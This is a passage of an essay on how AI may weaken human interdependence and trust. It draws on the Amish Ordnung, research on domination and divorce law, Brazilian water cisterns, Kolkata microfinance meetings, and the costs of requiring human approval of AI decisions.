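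Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions is easier to do on a large scale. *Cooperation After the Algorithm* (Codreanu, 2026) proposes "mandatory human gates" for decisions that can't be undone, along with enforced delays for risky actions and records that nobody can edit. These proposals are untested, and a single approver doesn't need anyone else. Requiring two people does more to make them rely on each other, as in the American military's rule that nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon alone. An AI company could similarly require two people from different teams to approve a model's release.

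Human approval can easily become a formality. If a proper check takes 20 minutes and 100 decisions arrive each day, the approver has 33 hours of work to do in an eight-hour day. Trivedi and colleagues point out that people also need the skills, information and attention to use their authority. They describe radiologists who get so used to AI that they catch fewer of the errors it misses, while their trainees learn from its annotations. A hospital could guard against this by having radiologists read some scans before they see the AI's answer, but that would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

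### How an Amish district decides

The Amish, a Christian group in North America, restrict technology partly to keep people dependent on each other. According to Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, they think the main danger of technology is that it makes individuals self-reliant. That is why members may hire a driver but not own a car, which means they still have to ask someone when they need a lift.

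Each Amish church district, with about 16 to 20 households, sets its own rules, known as the Ordnung. Some members may try out a new device while others discuss it, and leaders often wait to see how it affects another district, as Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?* explains. Members review the rules twice a year, before they take communion, and every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. The bishop controls the agenda and can delay a decision, though pressure from members can force one. Members promise at baptism to obey the rules, and a district may excommunicate those who break them, according to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*.

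Amish decisions about technology are often compromises. In 1910, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, gave up their home telephones together after gossip on the lines had led to quarrels. Families then put up shared phone booths at the ends of farm lanes. A century later, one settlement had about 100 building crews that needed to make calls while away from home. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes their solution, a landline phone wired to a box that connects it to the mobile network. It runs off a vehicle's cigarette lighter and is too bulky to carry. The crew shares it, everyone can hear the calls, and it can't send texts or go online. A similar approach to AI might put one assistant in a shared workshop instead of giving each person one to carry.

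Members of the Old Order Amish, the traditional branch, give up a great deal. They may not own a car, a television or a personal computer, attend high school or college, or start a divorce. Ems also points to limited medicine, strictly enforced gender roles and the shunning of people the church expels. Ems still kept meeting people who, despite such penalties, owned cell phones that their church forbade.

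The Amish show that a community can decide together which technologies to accept. They are weaker evidence that restricting technology helps people govern AI, because these accounts of Amish life don't measure trust. Amish rules also discourage members from joining public organisations, though some serve in volunteer fire companies. A group can therefore control its own technology very well while doing little to help control the technology other people use.

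### When needing someone means obeying them

The Amish rule against starting a divorce illustrates the main moral objection to keeping people dependent. A wife who can't leave may have to put up with whatever her husband does. Many philosophers call this domination. In one influential account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), one person dominates another by having unchecked power to interfere in their choices, even without using it. Even a kind husband would therefore dominate a wife who couldn't leave and had nobody to appeal to.

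Starting in 1969, many American states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, Stevenson and Wolfers compared states that changed their law at different times with states that didn't. Domestic violence fell by about 30% where the law changed, and suicide among women fell by 8% to 16%. The share of people who were married fell by only 1% or 2% in the first decade, so marriages that continued must have accounted for much of the drop in violence. Spouses may have treated each other better because either could now leave.

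These figures are uncertain. The violence data come from two surveys, in 1976 and 1985. Economists have also since found that comparing places that change their laws at different times can give misleading results when effects grow over time, as the effect on suicide did. But the general result is plausible, and it seems to conflict with the example of the two translators, where better outside options made cooperation harder.

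A simple bargaining model helps explain the difference. Suppose a couple's life together is worth 100. Each partner gets what they would have had alone, plus half of what the couple gains by staying together.

| | His outside option | Her outside option | Gain from staying | He gets | She gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Only her option improves | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
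| Both options improve by 20 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 30 |

If only the weaker person gets a better alternative to the relationship, the relationship becomes fairer and both people still gain by staying. If both people's alternatives improve equally, the weaker person's share is no larger than before, and the two no longer have a practical reason to stay together. So AI could make relationships fairer if it mostly helps people who are stuck in them, but if it helps everyone equally, it may weaken their ties without making them fairer.

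Dependence can also corrupt politics. In the dry north-east of Brazil, poor people often ask local politicians for water, medicine or medical treatment, and some give their political support in return. In *Vulnerability and Clientelism* (2022), Bobonis, Gertler and colleagues arranged for randomly chosen households to get their own water cisterns. Members of these households became 17% less likely to ask politicians for private favours. Requests fell by 38% among people who probably had an ongoing exchange with a politician, and didn't change among other people. A cistern also made a person about ten percentage points less likely to vote for a mayor running for re-election. Bobonis and colleagues report in their *Response to "A Comment on Vulnerability and Clientelism (2022)"* that other researchers have since reproduced the findings from the study's data.

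This is some of the strongest evidence against trying to preserve people's need for each other. The cisterns made voters less dependent and probably freer to vote as they wished, which should make politicians easier to hold to account. An AI that helped people claim benefits or fight an eviction could do the same. It could also spare people smaller humiliations. A blind woman who has an AI read her letters doesn't have to let a neighbour see what she owes the bank.

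### Is mutual need any better?

Defenders of interdependence can reply that the dependence in these cases is one-sided. The villager needs the mayor's water far more than the mayor needs one vote. But when two farmers help with each other's harvests, either can refuse to help if the other behaves badly.

This reply is partly right, but equal need doesn't guarantee good treatment. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other at any moment, and thinks they dominate each other. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees because he takes domination to be a complaint about unequal status. Few people would want to live like that, whether or not it counts as domination. One-sided dependence, meanwhile, can be harmless. A baby needs its parents far more than they need it, but laws against abuse and relatives who would notice it make it riskier for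 the parents to misuse their power. Both examples suggest that outside checks matter more than whether the need is equal.

Mutual dependence can also become one-sided. Once the café owner has an AI to help with her van, the mechanic still needs lifts to his appointments but has less to offer in return. AI will probably replace some people's contributions years before others', so many equal relationships could become unequal for a while.

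Taylor (2013) argues in *Market Freedom as Antipower* that people are safest from domination when they have several others to turn to. In a mining town with one employer, workers have to accept bad treatment because nobody else is hiring. Taylor cites Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a thousand customers is obliged to all of them but not "absolutely dependent" on any one. This kind of interdependence seems the most worth keeping, because the tradesman still needs other people but no one person can tell him what to do.

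Dependence spread across many customers and suppliers is the kind that AI might reduce most, by replacing them with a few companies. Cockburn (2021), in *Varieties of economic dependence*, argues that welfare states rearrange economic dependence rather than create it, and the same is probably true of AI. By Taylor's reasoning, people who stop relying on their neighbours should at least be able to move to a rival AI company easily.

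Having a lot to lose if a partnership ends helps keep people honest, but it also traps those whose partner is abusive. No policy can fully remove this tension, so a society that keeps it feasible for people to leave must accept losing some of the cooperation that depends on their being unable to.

### Would artificial need still produce trust?

The Kolkata experiment included a partial test. Another 32 groups had to meet every week but repaid only once a month, so most of their meetings had no financial purpose. At the first few, the loan officer led a ten-minute discussion on a topic such as recipes or street safety. Officers often cancelled the meetings where they had no money to collect. Only half the groups met as often as the rules required, and average attendance was 56%, compared with 81% at ordinary repayment meetings.

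Yet the meetings seem to have worked when they took place. Heavy rain early on led officers to cancel more of them, so Feigenberg and colleagues could compare groups that met more or less often partly by chance. They estimated that weekly meetings reduced later defaults by at least as much as in the main experiment. This assumes that the early rain affected later defaults only through the cancelled meetings. If so, getting people to hold artificial meetings is harder than building trust through them.

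However, the women really did need each other. They were poor, had little insurance and could use a friend who would lend them money in a bad month. The meetings helped them find one. Nobody knows whether meetings would do as much for people who have an AI and a secure income and so need less from their neighbours.

Sport creates a more artificial kind of need, because a footballer needs teammates only while playing. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Salma Mousa (2020) added Muslim players to randomly chosen Christian amateur teams. Six months later, Christians from the mixed teams were more likely to train with Muslims, but not much more likely to attend a mixed social event or visit a restaurant in a mostly Muslim city. The effect stayed mostly within football, which is a serious limitation if the aim is trust in strangers.

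Forcing people to rely on each other may weaken the effect further. A rule that leaves people no choice but to help produces what the Yamagishis called assurance, not trust. Unlike people who join a football team, people whose government bans a useful AI assistant haven't chosen to rely on others, and they may just resent the ban.

### Who could afford it?

Regular contact is cheap enough that some companies might pay for it. In Kolkata, where the typical second loan was about 7,400 rupees, a few hours of meetings cut defaults by 5.2 points. If defaulters had repaid nothing, that would have saved the lender about 385 rupees, or roughly $10, per client. The real saving was smaller, since many defaulters probably repaid part of the loan.

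Doing without AI would cost far more. Suppose a firm pays two people $100,000 each for work that one person could do with an AI. A rival that employs one person and uses an AI can charge little more than half as much. The first firm can compete only if its clients think the second person is worth the difference. Codreanu argues that speed and profit also push companies towards minimal oversight, because users bear the losses when an AI makes a mistake. A law that applied to every firm would remove the first firm's disadvantage against domestic rivals but not against foreign ones.

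Trivedi and colleagues argue that competition produces cooperation only when the parties meet repeatedly, recognise each other and can punish cheats before the damage builds up. AI systems often deal with each other anonymously, and companies can retrain them or release them under another name. This makes it harder for competition to solve the problem in the way some people expect, with customers abandoning AI systems that behave badly.

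To cope with competition, the Amish restrict technology most where they face the least competition. Their schools allow almost no technology and their homes only a little, while builders on distant sites may use much more. Some shops still limit their use of the phone, telling customers that the best time to call is between 6.30 and 7 in the morning, when the owner stands by an outdoor phone. A country could similarly let its factories automate but reserve places on juries and local councils for people, since no foreign company can undercut them there.

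That approach doesn't work for the laboratories that build the most powerful AI, because they do face foreign rivals. If requiring a second human approval delayed each model by a month, a government might drop the requirement for fear of falling behind, unless other countries had agreed to a similar one.

People also have to cooperate to introduce any such restriction. Amish districts can ask members to give up a phone because those members already rely on each other and have promised to obey. Residents of an ordinary town have made no such promise, and the town can't expel those who keep an AI in secret. It would be easier for them to agree on limits while they still need each other than after they stop.
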